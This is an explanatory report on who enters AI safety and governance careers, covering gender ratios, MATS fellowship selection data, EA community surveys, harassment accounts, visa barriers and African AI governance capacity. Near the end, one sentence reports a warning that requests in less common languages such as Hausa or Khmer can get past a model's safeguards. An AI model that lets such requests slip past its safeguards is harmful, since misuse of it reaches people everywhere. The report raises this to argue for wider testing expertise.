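# Demographic and Geographic Diversity in AI Safety and Governance Careers

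## Who enters AI safety work: the figures on gender, country and education

AI safety is research that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and AI governance is the accompanying work on laws, company rules and international agreements. Both became paid careers only recently. The people in these careers are mostly men, mostly live in a few rich countries, and often arrived through the same networks. They disagree about why this is so, whether it matters, and how wider recruitment would affect the quality of the research. The data on who works in the field are patchy and come mostly from one survey of researchers, one fellowship's application files, and a survey of a related movement.

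### The way in, and the size of the field

The "talent pipeline" in AI safety runs from a first interest in the field, through courses and fellowships, to a job and then a senior role. For researchers, most of the selection happens at the fellowship stage. A fellow spends some months on a project under an established mentor, then uses the result to look for a job. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* catalogues the projects offered by four such programmes: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is the most useful here because it has published detailed figures on its applicants. It takes about 120 fellows per cohort and pairs them with about 100 mentors. For its tenth cohort, in summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7%) received offers, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*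 (2026). Many other fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, funded and staffed much of early AI safety. Of roughly 2,300 AI safety papers accepted at the three main machine learning conferences since 2019, 120 credit Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the largest funder with roots in the movement. Only 10 credit the next most frequently credited philanthropic funder. But most safety papers now come from people with no visible tie to the field's own organisations or funders. Papers with such a tie went from five of nine at those conferences in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. This limits what the demographic figures below can show, since nearly all of them describe the EA-adjacent part of the field.

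There appears to be no census of the AI safety field by gender, nationality or education. AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 worked on technical research and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. These figures count staff at organisations that a diligent person could find by searching the web, and they are too low in some places and too high in others. The 2025 count leaves out safety researchers in ordinary university departments and many Chinese groups. It lists 10 people at a Berkeley centre whose own staff would put the number nearer 18, and 25 at a Cambridge institute where, by one insider's guess, perhaps a quarter work on the governance of very advanced AI. MATS commissioned a fuller map of headcounts and budgets in spring 2026.

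### Men and women at each stage

The evidence on working researchers comes from a survey. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on about 125 people who work on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Men made up 84% of the sample and outnumbered women by around nine to one, so there must have been about a dozen women. Most respondents were under 30, and virtually all came from a post on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears. The sample did include people at OpenAI, Anthropic and several safety non-profits, and 18% of respondents led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Still, a sample with about a dozen women, drawn almost entirely from one website, is weak evidence about a whole field, and safety researchers who never read LessWrong had little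 chance of being included.

MATS's counts from around the same time show a less extreme ratio among newcomers and a more extreme one among their elders. In winter 2023–24 it had 4.6 men per woman among applicants, 4 among the fellows it chose and 12 among the mentors. For summer 2024 the ratio among applicants dropped to 2.6. (The join with later figures is rough: the 2026 analysis described below leaves that cohort out, on the ground that it collected no demographics.)

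The share of women drops sharply between fellows and mentors. Women may leave the field before reaching senior posts, or fail to win those posts. Alternatively, the mentors of 2023 may have entered the field years earlier, when hardly any women did. Data from a single point in time can't distinguish between these explanations. A study that followed the same people for a few years would, but nobody has published one for AI safety.

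The EA community, from which the field recruits, is less male than the researchers in the 2024 survey. Among respondents to that year's survey of the EA community, 68.8% were men and 26.3% women, or about 2.6 men per woman. Men were also more likely to name research as their main career strategy (20.2% against 14%). Together, these figures imply nearly four men per woman among would-be researchers in all subjects, not only AI. That is close to the ratio among MATS fellows in 2023–24 and far below the nine men per woman in the survey of researchers. The make-up of EA could therefore explain a good part of the gender imbalance among people entering the field, but hardly all of the imbalance at later career stages.

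AI as a whole is also mostly male, so a male majority alone doesn't make AI safety unusual. Fortune (2026) reported a Stanford finding that women are 30.5% of AI professionals. According to LinkedIn figures reported by HR Brew, women filled 26% of new AI roles in 2025 and 13% of executive posts at AI companies. One woman in ten is low by comparison, but the share of women among MATS applicants in summer 2024, about 28%, seems typical of AI.

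Men and women also differ in which topics interest them. Among 719 applicants to MATS's summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes who gave their gender, interest skewed most towards men in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how the internal parts of a neural network function. It skewed most towards women in AI governance, and also towards women in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work together with each other and with people. MATS attributed this to the applicants' likely training, since software engineering and physics are about 80% male and the humanities are about 60% female. That is plausible, but it is a guess based on the make-up of whole professions, and the applicants' own degrees would be a better test. If it is right, a survey of technical researchers will overstate the proportion of men in the wider field that includes governance.

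### What MATS's selection records add

In May 2026, MATS released a much larger body of evidence, an unsigned 31-part analysis of its own selection process (MATS, 2026). MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026) gives the figures on gender, and its *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives the totals for completed applications. In the table, "passed" means that the applicant cleared the mentors' bar at the end of the process. The percentages of women and the pass rates cover only people who gave a gender.

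| Cohort | Completed applications | Gave a gender | Women among these | Women who passed | Men who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 878 | 517 | 24% | 14 of 126 (11.1%) | 31 of 377 (8.2%) |
| 8 | 1,454 | 845 | 27% | 12 of 228 (5.3%) | 42 of 597 (7.0%) |
| 9 | 1,296 | 700 | 29% | 21 of 205 (10.2%) | 45 of 484 (9.3%) |
| 10 | 2,210 | 1,373 | 31% | 30 of 430 (7.0%) | 76 of 918 (8.3%) |
| All four | 5,838 | 3,435 | 29% | 77 of 989 (7.8%) | 194 of 2,376 (8.2%) |

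The share of women rose in every cohort, and the seven-point rise is larger than chance would normally produce in samples this size. By cohort 10 the pool had about 2.1 men per woman, a lower ratio than in the EA community in 2024 and the same as among AI professionals in general. MATS does not claim credit for the rise, because its own outreach and a change in who takes an interest in AI safety would have the same effect on these figures.

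Women passed at a higher rate than men in MATS cohorts 7 and 9 and at a lower rate in cohorts 8 and 10. Over all four cohorts, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men passed. If women had passed at the men's rate, about 81 would have passed instead of 77. Women were 29% of the applicants who gave a gender and 28% of those who passed, so MATS cohorts are mostly male mainly because most applicants are men.

The estimate of a small gap is uncertain because only 77 women passed. Women's true chance of passing could be anywhere from about a quarter lower than men's to about a quarter higher, so the data rule out a large disadvantage for women but not a modest one.

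The comparison also leaves out many applicants, because about 41% of those in these four cohorts gave no gender. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026), which concerns a coding test, counts 117 people who passed the bar in cohort 9, but the gender table has only 68. At least 49 successful applicants, more than two in five, are therefore missing. If women are more or less likely than men to leave the question blank, the pass rates could shift either way. The measure of success also changes between cohorts. The figures for cohorts 7 and 8 treat acceptance onto the programme as passing the bar, while those from cohort 9 onwards use actual offers. An applicant in the earlier cohorts whom a mentor thought good enough but had no room for may therefore count as a failure.

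Equal pass rates do not show that reviewers treated men and women equally. If women who doubt their chances tend not to apply, the women who do apply may be stronger on average than the men, and equal pass rates would then mean that reviewers were marking women down. If the women were weaker on average, equal rates would mean that reviewers were favoring them. Distinguishing these cases would require comparing men and women with similar records, which the gender table does not do.

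Applicants' choice of track may also contribute to the gender gap in offer rates. In cohort 10, 107 of the 1,683 applicants to the empirical track received offers (6.4%), compared with 17 of the 445 applicants to the policy and strategy track (3.8%). People could choose several tracks, so the groups overlap. If women still lean towards governance, some of them have a lower chance of an offer for reasons unrelated to how reviewers see women. That alone could produce a gap as small as the pooled one. A breakdown by gender within each track would show whether it does.

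The table also covers only people who finished an application, so it leaves out those who never heard of MATS and those who heard of it but thought it wasn't for them. It doesn't cover what fellows did afterwards either. MATS (2026) surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, but the 123 respondents were self-selected, so successful alumni are probably over-represented, and the results aren't broken down by gender.

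### Country, race and university

The evidence on country is even weaker. There seems to be no reliable count of AI safety researchers or organisations by country, and the tally of about 1,100 staff does not break them down by location.

The nearest substitute for data on entrants is a count of papers. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, covers about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. Some 40% had American authors, 19% European and 12% Chinese. Among the most-cited tenth of articles, the American share was 58%, with China at 20% and Europe at 15%. American dominance is probably real, but the other shares are less reliable. The collection includes only articles with an English title or abstract, which excludes some Chinese work. ETO also defines the field very broadly, including algorithmic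 fairness and gender bias as well as the risks that MATS fellows study, and a prolific laboratory is counted many times. An Indian researcher who moved to California to do this work might appear as American or Indian, depending on how the database records nationality, and that distinction matters for the question of who enters the field.

The EA community's 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, though most do not work on AI and nobody knows how well they represent the movement. Among respondents, 34.4% lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain, 32% elsewhere in Europe, with Germany and the Netherlands well ahead of the rest, and 20% everywhere else, including Canada and Australia. About 7% came from low- and middle-income countries, half of them from Brazil, India, China and the Philippines. London had 6.7% of respondents and the San Francisco Bay Area 5.7%. Most respondents lived outside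 the major hubs, the cities where employers and funders cluster, so the jobs may well be more concentrated than the people who might want them.

Among respondents living in Britain, 34% came originally from another country, compared with 12% in the United States. Counting members by residence therefore makes the movement look more British than counting them by origin would.

Three quarters of respondents described themselves as White and 10.3% as Asian. The White share has fallen slowly from 88.5% in 2017. The survey uses American racial categories, which fit other countries poorly. MATS publishes pass rates by race but considers them hard to interpret, because most groups are small and many applicants in cohort 9 left the question blank.

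The EA survey is again the best available source on education. Of the respondents who named a university, almost 30% had attended one ranked in the world's top 25 and almost 80% one in the top 200. Oxford was the most common, followed by Cambridge and Harvard. EA groups did much of their early recruiting on those campuses, so the list partly reflects where the movement recruited.

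## The case that the field loses capable women, and what is disputed in it

The talent argument concerns women who might have joined AI safety, or stayed, if they had found the field more welcoming. Counts of people entering the field leave them out. In a 2023 discussion under the announcement of Athena, a mentorship programme for women in alignment research, one commenter backed the programme because "we need everyone we can get". If many capable people feel unwelcome in AI safety because of their gender, the field does less good research than it could. That should worry anyone who wants the research to succeed, even if they doubt that mixed teams have better ideas and don't value diversity for its own sake.

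The argument holds only if the missing women are strong researchers and the field can change their reasons for staying away. It also depends on how easily the field can replace them. MATS made offers to fewer than 6% of its applicants for summer 2026, so if one good applicant stays away, another gets her place, and the loss is only the difference in ability between the two. The field probably has no similar surplus of people able to supervise others. A woman who leaves after five years may therefore be a greater loss than one who never applies, though an exceptional researcher who never applies would be a large loss too.

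### What women in the field describe

A woman who had worked full-time in AI safety research for five years gave the most specific account in the Athena discussion. She was often the only woman at lab meetings and workshops, and very often the only one not married to a man who was also there. This didn't bother her, but she could see why it would put others off. She had more trouble finding a mentor. For a while, she wrote, every senior researcher she approached about a project "tried to date me instead, then avoided me after I turned them down". Most of these men were respectful, but it happened so regularly that it harmed her career. She thought more senior women, and more of them available as mentors, would help. She also found the field less openly hostile to women than neighbouring communities, and had noticed far more women among recent entrants than among people who had joined five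 or more years earlier.

Another commenter pointed out that a lopsided ratio makes this problem worse even if the men behave no differently. Suppose that one man in twenty makes one unwelcome approach to a female colleague each year. In a group of 50 men and 50 women, that comes to 2.5 approaches a year, or one per woman every twenty years. With 90 men and 10 women, roughly the ratio in the 2024 survey of alignment researchers, it comes to 4.5 approaches a year, or one per woman about every two years. Each woman in the second group therefore receives nine times as many approaches. If the men also control mentorship, she may lose a supervisor each time she refuses one.

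Other complaints concern status at work. In *History of diversity efforts and trends in EA* (2025), Julia Wise, who works on community problems at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), describes interviews she did between 2017 and 2022 for four organisations with especially homogeneous staff. She spoke to women who had worked or interned there and to women who had turned down jobs, whom staff surveys miss. Some researchers found it discouraging to be taken for visitors or for operations staff, who handle offices, events and logistics. Where an organisation treated its operations staff badly and most of them were women, each problem made the other worse. Women who were heavily outnumbered felt that speaking up was riskier and that their mistakes would reflect on women in general. Some also disliked invitations that gave their gender as the reason. Wise doesn't name the organisations, so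 some or all of them may work on causes other than AI.

More serious allegations became public in 2023, when seven women connected to EA told TIME they had experienced misconduct in the community, ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. One of the women who spoke to TIME, an AI researcher writing under the name Lucretia, then published her own account. She alleges that a sexually abusive subculture overlapped with part of the AI safety scene in Silicon Valley and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and that an AI community in Silicon Valley retaliated when she reported harm. She believes this needlessly held back her career in alignment. Much of her account concerns Silicon Valley's wider start-up and shared-house scene, and she says she later found an AI research community in another city where such behaviour was far less common.

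If true, these accounts show that the problem exists and how it can damage a career, but not how common it is. Nobody knows how many other women had similar experiences and kept quiet, or how many had none, so the seven women in TIME could be most of the cases or a small fraction of them. Women who have left the field are also unlikely to be commenting on its forums. CEA's community health team drew on about 40 interviews with women and non-binary people for a 2023 project on gender in EA, but shared the results only with people who run EA organisations, offices and groups. Estimating a rate would require a survey that asks a whole cohort of fellows, including those who later left, about specific experiences over a fixed period. Nobody seems to have published one for AI safety.

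### Whether women leave sooner

Some of the clearest figures on departures come from *Are men more likely to attend EA London events?*, an analysis by David Nash and a colleague of attendance at a local EA group from June 2016 to March 2018. Almost equal numbers of women and men came only once (481 and 473), but 31% of the men came back at least once, compared with 20% of the women, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Only 12 women came seven times or more, compared with 44 men. Each year, women made up 33% to 40% of attendance at social events and 45% to 56% at talks, reading groups and other events.

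The London data give little support to the idea that women don't return because they dislike being outnumbered. Women who never returned had first attended events that were 49% female on average, compared with 45% for women who did return. However, few of these newcomers can have been the only woman in the room, so the comparison doesn't test the situation the AI safety researcher described.

Women may also return less because of what they studied. *Bridging EA's Gender Gap*, by Bakker and Bos, collects ideas from about 60 people at a 2022 EA conference in Rotterdam. In fifteen-minute brainstorming sessions, participants guessed that men dominated discussions and flirted in professional settings, and that some conversations felt like a contest over who reasoned best. One reader of the write-up argued that EA recruits from male-dominated subjects, so its gender ratio can't change much until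 it recruits from others. Another replied that in London women were coming and then not returning. A third suggested that both could be right, since women at a first event might have studied different subjects from the men, and subject might predict who returns. Comparing men and women with the same degree would help to settle this, but the published London figures don't include degrees.

Contrary to the talent argument, one reader of the London figures concluded that if men return more often, a group should focus on attracting men. That makes sense if the aim is to raise attendance in the short term. But if women don't return because of something the group could fix, focusing on men would mean giving up on half the people who showed an interest.

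Among people who still take part in EA, ratings of their experience differ only slightly by gender. Wise reports that women and non-binary attendees at EA Global conferences rated how welcome they felt at 4.46 out of 5, compared with 4.56 for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the 2024 survey of the EA community, men rated their satisfaction at 7.24 out of 10 and everyone else at 6.88. Men were also slightly more confident that they would still be involved in three years. Both of these survey differences were statistically significant. Neither source covers people who have left, so the scores could be similar whether few or many women had left.

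People who joined EA in 2024 were more evenly split between men and women than the community as a whole. Either EA now attracts more women, or women have always made up a larger share of newcomers and then dropped out faster than men. Newcomers in the 2022 survey were less evenly split, which suggests that recruitment has changed, but doesn't show that the women who joined recently will stay.

### The dispute over hiring

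One critic in the Athena discussion questioned whether male-dominated workplaces exclude women, citing a 2023 review of academic science by Stephen Ceci, Shulamit Kahn and Wendy Williams. The three held opposing views on gender bias and spent nearly five years challenging each other's reading of the evidence. The table lists their findings for tenure-track academics between 2000 and 2020, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science*.

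| Area | Finding |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Early-career women generally more likely than men to get posts in mathematics-heavy fields, including computer science; equally or slightly less likely in others |
| Grants | Roughly equal success among applicants; a slight advantage for women in the United States and a significant one for men in Europe and Canada |
| Journal acceptance | No significant difference |
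| Recommendation letters | No difference in letters written after 2000 |
| Teaching evaluations | Lower ratings for women, although their students learn as much |
| Salary | Women earn 3.6% less after adjustment for rank, field, experience and other factors |

Hiring experiments support the same conclusion. *Underrepresentation of Women in Science* recounts how Ceci and Williams asked academics to rate three short-listed candidates for a post. The academics preferred the woman by two to one when the candidates were equally excellent, but this preference vanished when the man was slightly stronger. The critic concluded that hiring in male-dominated academic sciences, on balance, excludes men.

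Another commenter accused the critic of cherry-picking. The review covered six areas and found parity in three, an advantage for women in one and a disadvantage in two. None of the six was sexual harassment, which the commenter called the source of most gender-based complaints in EA. The critic agreed that harassment was a problem but answered that the disputed claim was about exclusion from jobs, which made hiring the relevant area. The two were partly arguing over the word "excluded", which can mean that employers turn women down or that colleagues treat them so badly that they leave.

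The critic seems mostly right about jobs. The review is strong evidence about academic hiring, and the nearly equal pass rates for men and women at MATS are consistent with it. But faculty committees judge people with years of published work, while AI safety often takes people with very little. *Women have substantial advantage in STEM faculty hiring*, the paper on the experiment with the stronger male candidate, acknowledges earlier studies that found bias against women in hiring a laboratory manager and in answering emails. It suggests that bias may arise when evaluators lack good information about a candidate. MATS applications include tests, which give reviewers a good deal of information. A senior researcher has very little when a stranger writes to ask for mentorship, and no published pass rate covers such requests.

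Fair hiring can also coexist with a hostile workplace, because a hiring process assesses only the people who apply and doesn't control what happens to them afterwards. If an employer fairly hires 50 men and 50 women, and 5% of the men and 10% of the women leave each year, about 30 men and 17 women remain after ten years. Women's share of the group falls from half to little more than a third. These rates are invented, but the review reports that women are more likely than men to leave academia, although they publish as much while working as researchers.

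A British survey of 732 academics in science and engineering, *How harassment is depriving universities of talent* (Litzellachner, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), had similar results. Men and women did not differ in the career opportunities they reported, but women reported more harassment, which was linked to a stronger intention to leave. The researchers recruited people through their own networks and questioned them only once, so the survey can't establish that harassment caused the intention to leave.

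Family life is a competing explanation. Women apply for tenure-track posts at a lower rate than men, and Ceci and colleagues attribute much of this gap to women who have children or plan to. But *Devaluation underlies gendered US faculty departures across disciplines and institutions* (Spoon, Mendy and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 6,615 current and former American professors said needed to be different about their jobs, and they mentioned caring duties much less often than almost any other topic. Among current professors, 38% of women and 16% of men described feeling devalued, meaning that colleagues or institutions excluded, disrespected or mistreated them, or held them to different standards. In the study's statistical models, feeling devalued accounted for more of the gender gap in leaving than the other eleven topics combined.

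People may rewrite their reasons for leaving in hindsight, so Spoon and colleagues also checked who left in the two years after the survey. Of the 42 women who left, 45% had already mentioned feeling devalued, compared with 14% of the 97 men. The gap between men and women was no smaller in fields with more women, which suggests that adding women won't solve the problem by itself. The gap was 18 percentage points in computer science, the discipline closest to technical AI safety, and 39 in engineering. However, only 14% of the professors contacted replied, and people with heavy caring duties may have had less time to do so. Tenured professors are also in a very different position from fellows in their twenties on short contracts. The study makes it plausible that AI safety loses women through everyday treatment at work, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

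### What organisations have tried

If the field loses women mainly after they join, changes to hiring can have only a limited effect. EA organisations have tried many such changes, including personally approaching promising candidates from underrepresented groups, rewording job advertisements, relying more on trial tasks and hiding applicants' names in the early stages. Wise reports that some organisations now have more diverse staff, though not necessarily in leadership, and that she has heard mixed opinions about the effects. Several found that hiding names didn't seem to help underrepresented candidates, which is what one would expect if reviewers hadn't been marking them down. One organisation had kept hiring rounds open until suitable candidates from these groups appeared, but stopped because its programmes were struggling without staff. In most cases, Wise also couldn't tell whether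 the interviews at the four organisations had led to useful changes.

At least one outreach effort has reportedly succeeded. After EA Sweden changed its communications, ran workshops and offered focused career coaching, the numbers of women among its new members and at its national conference rose significantly. This result concerns recruitment into effective altruism, a broader movement than AI safety, and does not show whether the women stayed.

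Other projects support women directly. Kathryn Mecrow-Flynn and Catherine Low founded Magnify Mentoring in 2019, after a discussion at an EA Global meetup, to mentor women, non-binary people and trans people who want to do more good with their careers. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, helps its graduates organise women's events. At some, guests talk in pairs for seven minutes at a time, while others begin with a short talk. More than 30 women came to each of five recent events and asked for more, so there is clearly demand. Women's events also make sense given the London figures, where mixed socials drew the smallest share of women. BlueDot hopes the events will help women stay in the field, but hasn't reported whether they do.

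Athena offered research training to women and people of other marginalised genders who had some experience of research or technical work. Its founder, Claire Short, based the programme mainly on interviews with women in alignment and EA. Participants spent a week together in Oxford, then worked remotely with established researchers for two months, and afterwards got help finding a position. The announcement also cited two studies in favour of women-only programmes, but a commenter who checked them found that one followed seven women on a group project and the other collected favourable reviews from 74 participants. Neither had a control group. Short replied that she regretted giving the studies so much emphasis.

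The first cohort, in early 2024, had 12 mentors and 13 fellows. In *Athena 2.0*, a Manifund appeal to fund a second round, Short reported that some participants had gone on to MATS and other programmes. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked how much of this was due to Athena, since those people might have got into MATS anyway. Short had not asked participants that directly. Her closest question was whether they believed Athena would offer advantages they couldn't find elsewhere, and ten of the twelve who answered said yes. Going by the wording, this measured what they expected from the programme more than what they gained.

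Athena raised $20,000 for its first round and $8,000 for its second through Manifund, a site where donors fund small projects, according to Short's profile there. She planned the second round for early 2025. *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)*, a notice on an EA opportunities board, later advertised a ten-week version with a deadline in August 2025. There seems to be no public record of whether either of these later rounds took place, and the review of the first cohort that Short offered to share with potential funders doesn't appear to have been published. She could still compare the careers of the first fellows with those of applicants whom Athena narrowly turned down, but with only 13 fellows, the difference would have to be very large to distinguish it from chance.

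## The case for recruiting beyond the main cities and networks

The talent argument applies to geography as well as gender. People who work on AI safety outside the Bay Area and London, many of them in Africa, argue that the field misses capable people, that AI governance needs local expertise, and that the usual definition of AI safety is too narrow. These claims are independent and call for different remedies. For example, a gifted interpretability researcher from Lagos might do best to move to Berkeley, but a Nigerian negotiator at the United Nations needs to know Nigeria well.

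### What keeps people out

One African job-seeker moving into AI policy described repeated rejections from fellowships and mentorship programmes, and wondered whether location was a factor. They wanted mentors for people from poorer countries, entry-level or volunteer roles that don't require a long track record, and work that doesn't require moving abroad. They worried that selection might reward privilege as well as competence, but did not complain that standards were too high.

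Repeated rejection is weak evidence of bias, because it happens to almost everyone who applies. MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants for summer 2026. If ten programmes each had that offer rate and decided independently, an average applicant to all ten would have a 56% chance of being rejected by every one. Pass rates by country for people with similar records would show whether location lowers the odds further, but nobody seems to have published them.

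Other barriers are easier to see. A practitioner in Ibadan who helps run AI safety courses in Nigeria wrote in 2026 that the people doing such work in Africa "can be counted on two hands". Most do it alongside other jobs, with almost no funding. Grace Chege of ILINA, an African research programme on AI risk, cited scarce computing power and patchy electricity and internet access in a Brookings panel discussion, *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). These shortages matter more to technical researchers, who may need to run large models, than to people who write about policy.

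Language is a barrier too. A health worker in northern Nigeria who tried to translate an AI safety poster into Hausa, which has more than 60 million native speakers, found no word for "prompt" in its technical sense and needed a whole sentence for "deepfake". Maia Levy Daniel told the Brookings panel that even "AI safety" has no perfect Spanish translation. Most research careers in the field require English, so better translations would probably help the public and officials understand AI safety more than they would help would-be researchers.

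### Visas

Visa rules can stop someone who has already won a place from attending. The MATS programme runs in Berkeley and London for winter 2027, and it provides J-1 (exchange visitor) visas to foreigners who come to Berkeley, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. But the United States now restricts entry for nationals of 39 countries, 26 of them African, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*. Nineteen countries face a full ban, and the other twenty, including Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe, face a partial ban that covers student and J visas. The restrictions have no end date. Kenya, South Africa, India and Brazil are not on the list.

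MATS can usually offer a place in London to fellows who have trouble getting an American visa, but it gives no visa support there. A Nigerian fellow would therefore need another way to enter Britain, or a mentor willing to work remotely, which MATS considers case by case. GovAI, an AI governance organisation in London, does sponsor three-month British work visas for its fellows and accepts applicants from all countries, according to After School Africa's *GovAI UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track (£12,000 Salary)*.

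US employers often use the H-1B visa to hire skilled foreign workers. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for people outside the country. AIP's *Visa and immigration policy* reports that a federal court ruled the fee an unlawful tax in June 2026. Trump extended it in September, but another court then blocked it, so the government has suspended it while the cases continue. The administration has also proposed a $103,265 fee on petitions that count towards the annual cap. Universities and many non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap, so this second fee would fall mainly on companies and on non-profits without an exemption.

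Britain has made entry easier for established researchers. In August 2026 it opened its Global Talent visa to people backed by more than 100 further research organisations, though African researchers remain underrepresented among holders, according to Le360's *UK expands Global Talent visa* (2026). EIG Law's *UK Expands Global Talent Visa to More Companies* reports that the government also plans to let more technology companies host foreign researchers and interns for up to two years. Times Higher Education's *UK to reimburse visa fees for AI and quantum researchers* (2026) reports that the government announced possible refunds of visa fees for academics in AI. However, Osborne Clarke expects the qualifying period for permanent settlement to rise to ten years, according to its *UK Immigration Update* (2026). Most of the new routes require backing from an employer or institution, so they do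 little for a graduate looking for a first fellowship.

### Why employers stay close to what they know

The field has practical reasons to concentrate in a few cities. Researchers in the same building can share unfinished results, and a new fellow can learn from people who have made the same mistakes. MATS says daily contact with other fellows and the wider field is a core part of its programme, and it strongly encourages people to attend in person.

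Speed matters more when researchers expect very powerful AI within a few years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay that he likened to three years in other fields. The same haste favours colleagues who can talk on the day a result comes in. (The article's main worry, that a closed community reasons badly, is a separate matter from access to jobs.)

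Hiring someone familiar also takes less work. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was "just so much easier". A team has to check a stranger from the internet from scratch. For a team of three or four people, reading hundreds of applications could take weeks of research time, and one bad hire could set them back months. Such a team may reasonably choose a good candidate it knows over a stranger who is probably a little better.

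This reasoning is weaker for a large fellowship. MATS can spread the cost of vetting over about 120 places, and its graduates have a record that small teams can check. The benefits of attending in person are also less certain than they seem. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages, and both work remotely. A remote fellow loses the company of other researchers. That may be a large loss, but measuring it would require comparing remote and in-person fellows with similar application scores, and MATS doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

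### Do networks act as a gate?

MATS's records allow a rough test of how much connections matter. Applicants to cohort 10 could name two referees. Mentors reviewed the applicants who reached the last stage and ranked those they might take. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 49 of the 250 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation (19.6%), compared with 7.2% of the rest.

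Part of this gap comes from how MATS counted applicants. The group without a safety referee includes 412 people with no recorded referee of any kind, many of whom never finished a full application. Mentors ranked only three of the 412. Without them, the share of applicants lacking a safety referee whom mentors ranked rises to about 8.9%. Applicants with a safety referee were still roughly twice as likely to be ranked.

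Even so, about 140 of the 189 ranked applicants, or three in four, had no such referee, so MATS doesn't require connections, though they may help a great deal. Fellowships in general also seem to recruit from outside their existing networks. Among about 650 current and former fellows of nine AI safety and governance programmes, only 12.4% had done another such fellowship first.

The gap in ranking fits favouritism and real differences in experience equally well. A mentor may trust a colleague's word over a stranger's, or do a friend a favour, and so rank a connected applicant above an equally good outsider. But people often get a referee at a safety organisation by working there, and someone who has already done safety research is more likely to do well in a twelve-week project. MATS also explicitly rewards relevant experience. Research skills make up half of the composite score on its empirical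 track, and an applicant whose experience is distant from the mentor's topic keeps only 60% of the marks for those skills. An outsider can therefore score lower than an insider even when personal connections play no part.

If mentors had been ranking weak applicants highly because of their connections, those applicants should have done worse once they arrived. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* examined this for 86 fellows in cohort 9. The 32 with a referee from an AI safety organisation received an average mentor evaluation of 7.65 out of ten, and the other 54 averaged 7.31. This is weak evidence against crude favouritism, since with so few fellows the difference could be chance. Mentors had also often chosen the fellows they scored, and a mentor who favoured a colleague's protégé at selection might do so again when scoring.

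MATS then tested whether the referee helped predict mentor evaluations beyond what its reviewers' scores already predicted. For the 59 fellows with the necessary data, the review scores alone accounted for 18.3% of the variation in mentor evaluations, and adding the referee did not change that figure. The scores apparently already reflected whatever could be learned from the referee, perhaps because they included motivation to work on AI safety.

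That result has a serious limit, because only people who got into MATS have mentor evaluations. A correlation usually weakens when researchers measure it only among people already selected, an effect called range restriction. Suppose that, if MATS took everyone, applicants with a safety referee would average 6 out of 10 and the others 5. If MATS takes only people who would score at least 7, the two groups' averages might differ by only a few tenths among fellows. Having a safety referee would then barely predict scores among fellows, even though it predicted them well across all applicants. Applicants without connections may also have needed better work to get in, which would shrink the difference further.

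So the cohort 9 data can't show that a safety referee is worthless as a sign of ability among 2,200 applicants. They also give little support to MATS's recommendation, made after looking at the rankings, to show reviewers more prominently whether an applicant has such a referee. If the review scores already reflect this information, the change gains nothing and may push outsiders down the list. MATS could test this by hiding referees' employers from half of the reviewers and comparing the rankings.

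### Where local expertise matters most

Berkeley's advantages have little bearing on governance in other countries, because a policy researcher in California, however talented, can't join a Nigerian delegation. The practitioner in Ibadan also holds an appointment with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, and sits in on some of its AI discussions. The practitioner says African governments take part with little technical capacity and almost no exposure to ideas about catastrophic risk, even though the rules under discussion could last for decades.

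*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 11 (26.8%) of the 41 African countries assessed in an international index showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Only Kenya showed activity in all three of government policy, government action and work outside government. No African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. The index covers November 2021 to November 2023, so it misses later steps such as South Africa's draft national policy and the African Union's continental strategy, both from 2024.

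Much of the research and policy work on AI safety in Africa comes from experts living abroad and from universities and civil society, according to Segun and colleagues. This weakens the claim that expertise has to be local, since a Kenyan at Oxford can write a good paper about Kenya. But ministries and regulators still lack people who can apply that research.

A sceptic can accept these arguments and still doubt that wider recruitment reduces the chance of a global catastrophe. The practitioner replies that catastrophe could come through the gradual loss of human oversight, especially where institutions are weak and governments already use AI for surveillance. But the companies building the most advanced models are in the United States and China, and a better regulator in Abuja could not stop them from training a dangerous model. African expertise would affect the risk from such a model mainly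 through international agreements, so its value there depends on whether those agreements constrain the leading developers.

The case is stronger for misuse, which crosses borders. At the Brookings panel, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy cited scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia, which employ hundreds of thousands of people and cost Americans billions of dollars a year. People who test whether a model would help cybercriminals need to know how these criminals work, and experts in South-East Asia are better placed to tell them. Kraprayoon also warned that requests in less common languages can get past a model's safeguards. Anyone with a translation tool could exploit such a gap, so a weakness in Hausa or Khmer affects people everywhere.

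### How broad should "safety" be?

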